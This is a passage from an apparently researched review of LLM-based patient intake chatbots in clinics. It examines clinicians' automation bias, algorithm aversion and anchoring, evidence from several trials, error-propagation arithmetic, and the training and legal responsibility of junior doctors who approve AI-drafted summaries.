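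A fertility clinic may also be less able to turn the saved minutes into more appointments. In the Chinese hospitals, patients were already queuing, so a doctor who finished a minute early could call the next one. A clinic that books 45-minute slots would have to save 7.5 minutes on each of six visits to fit in a seventh. It could shorten every slot instead, but then visits with a poor summary would run late.

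The doctor could also keep the appointment at 45 minutes and spend more of it explaining the options. Some of the Boston doctors said that AMIE let them spend more of the visit on counselling and planning treatment, though Brodeur and colleagues did not time this. For a couple deciding whether to start IVF, a longer explanation may be worth more than a shorter appointment, but it is unlikely to reduce the clinic's waiting list.

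## How a pre-written summary affects clinicians' trust and judgement

An intake chatbot saves a doctor time only if the doctor relies on its summary instead of asking every question again. A doctor who gives the summary too little weight wastes the patient's effort and may miss something useful, but too much trust lets the chatbot's mistakes into the diagnosis and the record.

### Too little trust and too much

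Some doctors will ignore a good summary. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Roughly 75% of studies on this tendency have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts such as doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests LLMs on medical second opinions, mentions a possible example. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

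Other doctors, or the same doctors when busier, will accept a bad summary. One cause is automation bias, which is undue deference to a machine. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to do something because the system did not prompt it.

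A doctor who anchors on the first idea may check everything and still not change the diagnosis enough. Anchoring is a different problem from skipping the checks, and a colleague's referral letter can cause it as easily as a chatbot can.

Calibrated trust matches how often the tool is right in similar cases, and it can differ between lines of the same summary. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, GPT-4o recorded most facts correctly but named the right type of infertility in only 59% of histories. A doctor with calibrated trust would use its facts and largely disregard its classification.

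#### One missing pregnancy

The invented 34-year-old patient told the chatbot that she had had no pregnancies "that lasted". Suppose a surgeon cleared her womb after the miscarriage and her medical record includes a letter about the operation. This surgery can leave scars that make it harder to conceive. The chatbot's summary lists no earlier pregnancies. Because her periods are regular and her partner's semen analysis was normal, the chatbot suggests unexplained infertility as the most likely diagnosis. It also correctly notes that she has had her appendix out, which could matter because a burst appendix can scar the fallopian tubes.

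A doctor who distrusts chatbots doesn't read the summary and tries to take the whole history. The doctor learns about the miscarriage but runs out of time before asking about the appendix.

Automation bias could lead a doctor to make an error of omission, such as not asking about pregnancies because the summary gives no reason to. It could also lead to an error of commission, such as writing "never pregnant" despite having read the surgeon's letter that morning.

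An anchored doctor asks about pregnancies, hears about the miscarriage and corrects the history. But the doctor saw unexplained infertility suggested first, and it still seems right, so nobody looks inside the womb. The patient's diagnosis may still be wrong despite the corrected history.

A doctor with calibrated trust quickly confirms the patient's age, medicines and appendix operation, but asks about pregnancies from scratch, because a mistake there would lead to the wrong tests. When the miscarriage comes up, the doctor sets aside the chatbot's suggested diagnosis, which was based on a history that left out the pregnancy.

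### What clinicians said about AMIE

Brodeur and colleagues received clinician surveys for 60 of the 98 visits in Boston. In 16 of these visits, the clinician had not reviewed AMIE's material, more likely because it arrived late than because the clinician distrusted it.

In the other 44 surveys, clinicians answered as follows:

| Question | Yes | Neutral or undecided | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AMIE help you prepare? | 75% | 16% | 9% |
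| Was preparing with AMIE harmless? | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Do you trust the information from the AMIE conversation? | 64% | 32% | 2% |
| Did it change what you did in the visit? | 57% | 25% | 18% |

Clinicians trusted AMIE in 64% of cases, but this does not show that their trust was calibrated, meaning that they trusted AMIE more when it was right than when it was wrong. The percentage would be the same if they had trusted it in exactly the wrong cases. The question about trust also covered the whole conversation, so a clinician could answer yes because the history was good and still doubt the diagnoses.

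The 57% who definitely or probably changed their behaviour may have asked a better question or followed a false lead, and people are poor at judging which they did. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Compared with students whose accuracy stayed the same, both groups rated the AI as more influential, so they noticed its influence but apparently could not tell whether it had helped.

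Only one clinician thought that preparing with AMIE had been somewhat harmful. This is mildly reassuring, but a clinician whom AMIE had misled might not have known it yet, because the clinicians answered after the visit and Brodeur and colleagues waited eight weeks before settling on a final diagnosis.

The 38 missing surveys make these results uncertain. Clinicians reported reading the material and trusting it in 28 of the 98 visits (29%), but the share could be as high as 67% if every missing survey would have given the same answer. The range for changed behaviour is 26% to 64%. The true figures are probably in the lower half of these ranges, because a clinician who had not read the summary had little reason to fill in a survey about it.

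Brodeur and colleagues also interviewed the ten clinicians with the most patients in the study. These clinicians compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, but said they were often more detailed than the usual intake notes. The physicians who had supervised the chats considered AMIE closer to a resident, and warned against overreliance and anchoring. The two comparisons suggest different amounts of checking, since a doctor would normally repeat the important parts of a student's history with the patient but might act on a resident's history after a short discussion.

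### PreA's test for copying

In an analysis planned before the trial, Tao and colleagues looked for automation bias in doctors' clinical notes rather than relying on the doctors' own accounts. They randomly sampled 876 notes, 576 for patients who had used PreA, with or without help, and 300 for patients who had not. A language model for medical records turned each note into numbers representing its content. The researchers then trained a classifier on two-thirds of the notes to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on the remaining third. If doctors had pasted in PreA's text or regularly adopted its way of describing patients, the classifier should have detected this.

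It could barely tell the notes apart. Its F1 score for identifying the notes of PreA patients was 0.57 (p = 0.81). For comparison, suppose someone had labelled the notes by tossing a coin. About 66% of the notes labelled "PreA" would really have come from PreA patients, because that is their share of the sample, and the coin would have found half of all PreA notes:

$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{0.66 \times 0.50}{0.66 + 0.50} \approx 0.57$$

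The classifier therefore did no better than chance. Tao and colleagues also compared the history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment in the notes separately, and found no significant difference in any of them.

The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt PreA's content. It is good evidence against widespread copying, but weaker evidence that PreA didn't influence doctors' judgement. A doctor could read in PreA's summary that a patient has had no pregnancies, write "primary infertility" in their own words, and produce an ordinary-looking note. For diagnoses, tests and treatments, the researchers compared only how many the doctor had recorded. If a doctor replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from PreA, the number would stay the same. The classifier would also probably miss an influence that affected only a few visits in a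 hundred, even if those patients came to harm.

Basu objects more generally in his commentary that failing to find a difference between two sets of notes is weaker evidence than observing whether, when and how clinicians adopt, modify or reject the chatbot's diagnoses. He wants future trials to count how often the chatbot omits an important finding, reports an unsupported one or anchors the doctor's judgement.

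Other results from the trial give Basu's objection some support. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. Diagnoses that useful probably had some influence, although they may mostly have confirmed what doctors already thought. PreA's reports also agreed with the doctor's note in more than 90% of cases where the doctor had written something to compare. Either PreA was usually right or doctors tended to follow it. Researchers could separate these explanations by having PreA also interview control patients, hiding its reports from the doctors and counting how often the reports still agree with the doctors' notes.

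The trial tested whether doctors copied the chatbot's reports, but the reports appeared only on the patient's phone, which made copying difficult. A clinic that puts the chatbot's draft directly into the medical record removes that obstacle, so it can't assume its doctors would behave the same way.

### Experiments with wrong advice

A more direct way to measure automation bias is to give doctors wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians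 scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases had no inserted errors in either group. If the whole difference comes from the other three, physicians scored about 28 points lower on each case with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If wrong advice had no effect on those who didn't consult it, the loss among those who did was about 40 points per case.

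All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The training did not make them immune. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The trial also had no group without AI. GPT-4o probably raised the scores of the group with unchanged recommendations, so part of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Other research suggests that bad advice itself does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI.

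#### Agreeing with a hidden mistake

In a Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations, using deliberately hard cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but displayed them only in a randomly chosen part of the consultations. This let the researchers distinguish the suggestions' influence on physicians from coincidental agreement. The researchers did not plant any of the assistant's mistakes.

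When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see it. The second group presumably made the same mistake because the case misled them in the same way. The difference of 17 percentage points is the best estimate of the assistant's influence, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). With only 13 physicians, the study could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

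The assistant helped overall. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, so the comparison favoured it more than one in a clinic would. One of the study's listed affiliations is also the company that makes the assistant.

#### Measuring both failures together

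*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often doctors ignored good advice and how often they followed bad advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They could change each answer after seeing the one given by CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

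In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right. Physicians did not adopt the right answer in 61 of these (36%). In another 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 (35%). Physicians did not simply defer to CORA, but they often rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. Accuracy still improved because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong in these disagreements.

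None of these experiments involved real patients. In a clinic, the doctor can ask the patient whether she has ever been pregnant, so factual errors should be easier to catch than in the experiments. A suggested diagnosis is harder to check, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI when its output is hard to verify. The experiments are therefore probably a better guide to how doctors respond to an intake chatbot's diagnoses than to its patient histories.

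### A trial of summaries and full drafts

Chitla and colleagues could answer much of Basu's objection with their registered trial of history summaries and full draft notes. Unlike PreA's reports, both are ready for the medical record, so doctors can copy them freely.

The trial is designed to record how much doctors edit the AI's text and whether their final diagnosis matches an expert's. The two outcomes are more informative together, because a doctor who accepts every draft unchanged may be careless or may have received good drafts. If doctors with full drafts edited little and misdiagnosed more often than doctors with summaries, the suggested diagnoses would be the likely cause. The researchers also planned to count tests, prescriptions and referrals, which could show whether a draft leads doctors to order more.

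The registry entry has no results, and the study may be too small to show much about how doctors respond to wrong advice. Chitla and colleagues expected 5 to 15 eligible patients a week for two to three months. At five a week, three months would provide only about 65 of the planned 150 visits. Even if they recruited all 150, only 50 visits would have full drafts, and if the AI's diagnosis was wrong in 20% of those, there would be just ten wrong diagnoses to study. That would be enough to find an alarming problem, such as doctors accepting nine of the ten, but not to measure a moderate one.

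### How many errors reach the record

A simple model shows why the doctor's checking matters as much as the chatbot's accuracy:

$$\text{errors reaching the record} = \text{errors in the summary} \times (1 - \text{share caught})$$

Suppose that 100 summaries contain 30 errors, and that doctors who take the history themselves would put 15 errors into 100 records, since they mishear and forget things too. These numbers are invented, as are the table's figures for the share of errors caught.

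| | Errors in 100 summaries | Share caught | Errors reaching the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, careful checking | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| Chatbot, light checking | 30 | 30% | 21 |
| Better chatbot, careful checking | 15 | 60% | 6 |
| Better chatbot, very little checking | 15 | 10% | 13.5 |

When doctors check the chatbot's summaries carefully, the records contain 12 errors, compared with 15 when doctors take the histories themselves. Doctors would have to catch at least half of the chatbot's errors to keep the records from getting worse, and light checking catches too few.

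The better chatbot makes half as many errors, but it can still leave more errors in the record than the old one did with careful checking. This happens if doctors trust it so much that they catch fewer than 20% of its mistakes. Checking a better tool somewhat less would be reasonable, and it also saves doctors time. But doctors rarely find out how many errors they have missed, so they have little way to tell when they are checking too little.

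#### What doctors catch in practice

The best evidence on how often clinicians miss errors comes from a related task, checking AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 fictitious messages with draft replies, four of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each error properly. The physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

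At that rate, about 20 to 22 of the 30 errors in the example would reach the record. But these physicians had no patient in front of them to point out mistakes, so doctors checking an intake summary might catch more.

Doctors would probably catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose that 20 of the 30 errors are wrong facts and 10 are missing facts, and that doctors catch 80% of the wrong facts but only 20% of the missing ones. The record would then contain four wrong facts and omit eight facts it should include. Doctors would still have caught 60% of the errors overall, but missing facts would make up two-thirds of the errors that remain, up from a third of the original 30.

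Clinicians may miss omissions more often than factual errors because a patient can correct a wrong date when the doctor reads it out, but won't hear a fact that is missing from the summary. The evidence is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that Biro's physicians caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports that drafts clinicians chose to use had a 60% lower error rate (0.27 errors per draft against 0.69), but that subtle mistakes in clinical reasoning made up a larger share of the remaining errors, including failures to consider other diagnoses or to tell the patient when to seek urgent care.

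The model assumes that all errors are equally serious, and it leaves out anchoring, which can affect a diagnosis even after the doctor has corrected the history. It also leaves out how an error can spread once it is in the record. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), some AI-written summaries repeated an unsupported diagnosis that the researchers had planted in the patient's record. If a doctor accepts "never pregnant" once, the next summary may present it as established history.

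### Ways to help doctors catch mistakes

#### Hiding the diagnoses at first

One proposed remedy for anchoring is to give the doctor only the history at first, and to reveal the chatbot's diagnoses after the doctor has formed a view. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 randomised trial in which Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. The order may therefore matter less than expected, although an average improvement can hide mistakes in the cases where the AI is wrong.

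Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's can still be misled by it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded their own answer before they saw CORA's, and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases where CORA was wrong. They might have done worse if they had seen CORA's answer first, but no group in the study saw it first.

An intake chatbot's diagnoses can influence the doctor's judgement even when the doctor does not see them. AMIE told patients its possible diagnoses, so a patient could bring them up at the start of the visit. It also chose its questions according to the diagnoses it was considering, so the history could steer the doctor towards one explanation without naming it, for example by including many details about ovulation and few about the womb. Hiding the diagnoses works best with a chatbot that asks a fixed set of core questions and does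 not give the patient a diagnosis.

PreA lists evidence for and against each of its diagnoses. Its trial did not measure whether this reduced anchoring. Explanations of AI advice have a poor record in general because they can convince clinicians even when the advice is wrong. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (also summarised in *AI Consilium*), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

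#### Linking the summary to the patient's words

A chatbot could link each statement in its summary to the part of the conversation it came from. In the infertility case, a doctor who clicked on "no earlier pregnancies" would see that the patient had answered "none that lasted" and would know to ask more.

Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that such links can increase physicians' trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34.0% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 (92%) if they did not. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the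 study can't prove that the citations caused the difference.

CORA cited passages from medical literature, which can be on the right topic without proving the answer. A statement about a patient's history is easier to check against her own words, so links to those words should work better than CORA's citations did, provided that doctors open them. Links could do harm if they appear beside a suggested diagnosis. A patient's report of regular periods does not show that she has unexplained infertility, but a doctor who sees the report linked to that diagnosis may take it as support.

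#### Finding what is missing

Each link is attached to a statement in the summary, so it can't reveal a fact that the summary leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested whether a second LLM could find such omissions in clinical notes by comparing each note with the transcript. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how often the LLM scored the flawed note lower, with 0.5 being chance. Across eight versions of the checking LLM, the rate was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 for missing ones.

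The checker improved when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and raised a false alarm on 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and raised a false alarm on 6.2% of the complete ones. Even the second version missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes, so a clinic could use it to supplement the doctor's check but not to replace it.

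An infertility chatbot has an easier task because its developers know in advance which 22 items they want. Ordinary software can list the items that the chatbot never asked about or the patient never answered. That list would not have caught the missing miscarriage, because the chatbot asked about pregnancies and recorded the answer as none. A clinic would need both the list and the links, since they catch different mistakes.

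#### Marking uncertainty

Basu recommends that chatbots flag unsupported or low-confidence content. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn the doctor when a search has found only weak evidence. Deciding what to flag is difficult. The model's own confidence is a poor basis, since AMIE's confidence did not indicate whether its diagnoses were right.

It may be more useful to mark whether the patient stated each fact plainly, was unsure of it, or left the chatbot to infer it. The summary would then mark "No earlier pregnancies" as an inference from an ambiguous answer. The marks would have to be rare, because a doctor with 15 seconds to read a summary will not look into ten of them.

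#### Asking again

The doctor can ask the patient again about the few most important facts, regardless of what the summary contains. The wording probably matters. "So you've never been pregnant?" invites a nervous patient to agree and repeats the chatbot's mistake. "Have you ever been pregnant, even for a short time?" takes no longer and gives her a chance to mention the miscarriage. If the doctor asks this before opening the summary, the answer the chatbot recorded cannot influence the question.

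## What the tools ask of junior doctors

Asking the patient again works only if the doctor knows which facts matter. A fertility specialist has learned this from hundreds of patients, but in a teaching hospital the first doctor to see a patient is often a junior doctor, who is still in training or early practice. An intake chatbot could show junior doctors what a good history contains, but it could also produce histories that they must approve before they know how to check them properly.

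### The case for help

In the background to their infertility simulation, Liu and colleagues propose that a chatbot's report could guide novice physicians by listing necessary tests and associated risks. They did not test this with any doctors, but it is plausible. A resident in their first week at a fertility clinic may not think to ask about anti-Müllerian hormone, or whether a laboratory examined the tissue after a miscarriage. A summary that follows the 22-item template would include both.

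Two studies at Geneva University Hospitals tested something similar. *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With an Automated Medical History–Taking Device* (Schwitzguebel, Jeckelmann and colleagues, 2019) evaluated DIAANA, a program without an LLM that asks patients mostly multiple-choice questions about limb, back and chest-wall problems. It then gives the doctor a history summary and possible diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned 18 residents to work with or without this report. For each of 59 patients, a senior physician who had not seen the report also listed the possible diagnoses. Residents with the report named 75% of the senior physician's diagnoses, compared with 59% for residents without it. The report made little difference in simple cases, but when the senior physician listed three diagnoses, residents named 87% with it and 56% without it.

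DIAANA also made about five wrong suggestions per patient, and residents copied roughly a fifth of these wrong suggestions into their own lists. Schwitzguebel had spent three years helping to develop the tool, which is a reason to run an independent trial.

The later study, *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With a Digital Health History Device* (Healey, Schwitzguebel and Spechbach, 2025), found a smaller gain among 101 patients (79.3% with the tool against 70.5% without it). This evidence is weaker because the first 51 patients formed the control group and the next 50, recruited months later, had the tool. The difference was significant only after statistical adjustment (p = 0.13 before, 0.01 after). The residents averaged seven to eight years in practice, so the result may not apply to beginners.

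DIAANA's reports combined a history with suggested diagnoses, and either could have helped. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports a Japanese trial that tested whether adding suggested diagnoses to a history helped. In the trial, 22 doctors read 16 histories that an AI system had taken from real patients, and half of the doctors also saw the system's list of ten suggested diagnoses. Those who saw the list found the right diagnosis in 57.4% of cases, compared with 56.3% for those who saw only the history. The researchers chose cases so that the list was right only half the time, and a better list might have helped more. Still, the trial gives some reason to think that juniors would benefit more from a good history than from suggested diagnoses.

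### How checking falls to the junior

Senior doctors in teaching clinics leave much of the history-taking to juniors. If a chatbot takes the history, someone still has to check it, probably the same junior. Checking looks quicker than taking a history, so the clinic may allow less time for it.

Junior doctors can check a stated fact by asking the patient, but they need clinical knowledge to notice that one is missing. Suppose the summary for the invented infertility patient includes "appendix removed at 16", and she confirms this. A specialist would ask whether the appendix had burst, because that might have scarred her fallopian tubes. A junior doctor who doesn't know of this risk has no reason to ask, since the line in the summary is correct. A list of unanswered questions wouldn't help either, because Liu and colleagues' template has no item for a burst appendix.

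Suggested treatments raise the same difficulty. In Liu and colleagues' study of AI reasoning, experienced specialists assessed DeepSeek-R1's explanations, including its mistaken argument for ordinary IVF. The researchers did not ask any junior doctors to assess them, and a junior might well have found the argument for IVF convincing.

Even trained professionals can miss what an AI tool fails to point out. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers in Britain's breast-screening service. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with AI support and 71% without it. The study was small, used an unusually high number of AI errors and involved images rather than text, but a junior doctor reading a tidy summary may be similarly tempted to stop looking.

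The junior then signs the note, and doctors who read it later cannot tell that the junior lacked the experience to notice the gap.

### Residents in the AMIE study

The Boston study shows how a clinic can end up with this arrangement without intending it. Of the 77 clinicians who agreed to take part, 61 were residents, 11 were attending physicians (the fully qualified doctors who supervise residents) and 5 were nurse practitioners. The clinic scheduled 26 of the 100 patients with residents, 62 with attendings and 12 with nurse practitioners.

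Brodeur and colleagues sent AMIE's transcript and summary to the resident rather than the attending because residents at this clinic may work with several attendings, and nobody could predict which one would supervise a particular visit. An attending still had to oversee the final plan.

But an attending who has not seen the transcript can't compare it with the resident's account. If a resident reports "no earlier pregnancies", the attending can't tell whether the resident asked the patient or read it in AMIE's summary. One advantage is that an attending who has not seen AMIE's suggested diagnoses may think more independently. Schwitzguebel and colleagues kept DIAANA's report from the senior physicians who decided on treatment. Withholding the report protects patients only if the senior physician questions them directly or asks the resident where each fact came from.

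A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 summaries contain 30 errors and residents catch half of them. If attendings question the patients themselves, they might catch half of the remaining 15. If they only listen to the resident's account, they might catch a tenth:

$$\text{Attending questions the patient: } 30 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 7.5 \text{ errors remain}$$

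$$\text{Attending hears the resident: } 30 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 13.5 \text{ errors remain}$$

A second doctor's review of the history adds little when it depends on the first doctor's. If the chatbot's summary were in the patient's health record, the attending on duty could open it. Residents could also mark which facts they have confirmed with the patient.

Residents in the study had little chance to learn where AMIE goes wrong. The 61 residents had only 26 visits between them, so at least 35 never saw an AMIE patient, while the attendings averaged more than five each. The ten clinicians who compared AMIE's summaries to a medical student's work were those with the most patients, so they probably included few residents. The main survey results combine residents with everyone else, so they can't show whether residents trusted AMIE more.

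### Do juniors follow wrong advice more often?

Junior doctors are probably more likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, although the study closest to intake chatbots is small. In the Japanese trial, Harada and colleagues counted a commission error when every diagnosis a doctor wrote was a wrong one from the AI's list. Interns, in their first two years after graduation, made this error in 25.0% of their answers, residents in 12.5% and attendings in 9.4%. The trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but experience was a significant factor once the researchers adjusted for sex and trust in AI.

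These percentages represent 12 of 48 answers for interns, 8 of 64 for residents and 6 of 64 for attendings. Only three interns saw the list, so one unusually trusting intern could account for much of the difference. Trust may matter as much as seniority, since doctors who said they trusted the AI made commission errors in 19.8% of answers, compared with 8.8% for the others (p = 0.07).

A second analysis of the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), makes it less likely that interns would have written those wrong diagnoses without the AI's help. Among doctors who saw the AI's list, 70.2% of diagnoses matched it, compared with 55.1% among those who did not. Interns matched the list more often than their seniors only when they could see it.

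Most interns said they looked at the AI's list soon after reading the case, while most residents and attendings thought of their own diagnoses first. Asking junior doctors to do the same would take little effort, though the AI's errors could still mislead them.

A larger effect appears in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

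| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, and experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong. A clinic with a fairly accurate chatbot could look at average performance, conclude that its junior doctors had caught up with its senior doctors, and reduce supervision.

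Another breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared residents at two levels of training. The more advanced residents had about a tenth the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). That figure is very uncertain because the study included only 20 residents, who read text descriptions instead of images.

AI errors also mislead senior doctors. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Of the 46 physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, 43 had finished residency and 20 had practised for at least ten years after it, yet the group abandoned about a third of its correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount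 whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Where novices gain most

Several studies of LLM advice found that less experienced doctors benefited more, or that their disadvantage disappeared. None of them tested an intake chatbot.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* covers treatment decisions in acute stroke. With LLM support, the share of correct decisions rose from 66.7% to 83.3% for junior specialists and from 60.0% to 84.6% for non-specialists. Expert specialists improved too, but not significantly, probably because they had less room to improve.

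In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Significant differences between the levels disappeared after the physicians saw the LLM's suggestions. But with seven physicians at each level, the study could easily have missed differences that remained.

A third study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, found no significant difference in benefit by seniority (p = 0.10), but cautions that its sample of 42 physicians may have been too small to detect one. All 42 were intermediate or senior, so the study doesn't show how junior doctors would have done.

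These gains are compatible with the harm from wrong advice. Doctors who know less have more to gain from a right suggestion and more to lose from a wrong one. The average effect depends on how often the tool is right, which the formula calls *p*:

$$\text{average change in accuracy} = p \times \text{gain when right} - (1-p) \times \text{loss when wrong}$$

In an invented example, a novice gains 20 percentage points from right advice and loses 40 from wrong advice, while an expert gains 5 and loses 20. If the tool is right 75% of the time, the novice gains 5 points on average and the expert loses about 1. The novice should therefore use the tool and the expert should not, even though wrong advice harms the novice twice as much. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, both do worse with it. Harada and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation could worsen performance when its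 reliability was below 70%.

An average gain would not help the patients who received wrong advice, so junior doctors would still need supervision in difficult cases. A chatbot is also most likely to be wrong in these cases, and a junior doctor may not recognise them as difficult.

### Learning to take a history

A trainee who takes a history has to choose each question, decide which details matter and change direction when an answer doesn't fit. After seeing enough patients, the trainee builds what medical educators call illness scripts, mental outlines of who gets a disease, how it develops and what it looks like. Brodeur and colleagues note that experts think of likely diagnoses earlier in a conversation than novices do. A trainee who reads a finished summary sees the answers but does not practise choosing the questions.

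*Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, warns that trainees who treat LLMs as answer engines may lose the ability to form their own list of diagnoses. Much of its support comes from opinion papers and surveys.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from endoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured this loss, by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their centres began using AI routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

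The fall is worrying, but a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. The study also concerns experienced doctors who may have lost a skill, but trainees who always work from summaries may never acquire one. Spotting a growth on a screen is also quite different from asking a nervous patient about a miscarriage. None of the 2025–2026 studies discussed here measured how well trainees take a history after months of using an intake chatbot, so nobody knows how large this risk is.

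LLMs can also help trainees practise. *CaseMaster* (Ouyang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for learning to present a patient's case to other doctors, which requires selecting the relevant details from a history. Students prepare a presentation with LLM-generated material, then compare it with a reference answer. In a test with 12 medical students, the researchers saw signs of better presentations and a lower workload than with a conventional tool. The test was too small to support firm conclusions, but the design still has students do part of the work themselves.

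A fertility clinic could borrow this idea by having a resident take one patient's full history in each session, then open the chatbot's summary and look for differences. This would use up some of the time the chatbot saves. The resident also shouldn't assume the summary is correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that experts judged only 56.0% of the illness scripts GPT-4 wrote for 184 diseases sufficient for teaching. Newer models would probably do better.

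### Who answers for an approved summary

A doctor who signs a note takes responsibility for its contents, even if a chatbot drafted them. Negligence depends on whether the doctor fell below the customary standard of care. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that AI has no settled place in that standard, so a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one. The standard is clearer for facts in a history, because doctors already routinely ask patients about the important ones. A junior who signed "never pregnant" without asking would have a weak defence.

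Inexperience is unlikely to be an excuse, at least in England, where courts judge juniors by the standard of the post they hold. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor had put a catheter into a baby's vein instead of an artery. The Court of Appeal did not find him negligent, because he had asked a more senior doctor to check his work, but it found the senior doctor negligent for missing the mistake. A junior who doubts a chatbot's summary can protect both the patient and themselves by asking a senior to check it. The senior then takes on responsibility too, and needs to see the chatbot's transcript to check the summary properly.

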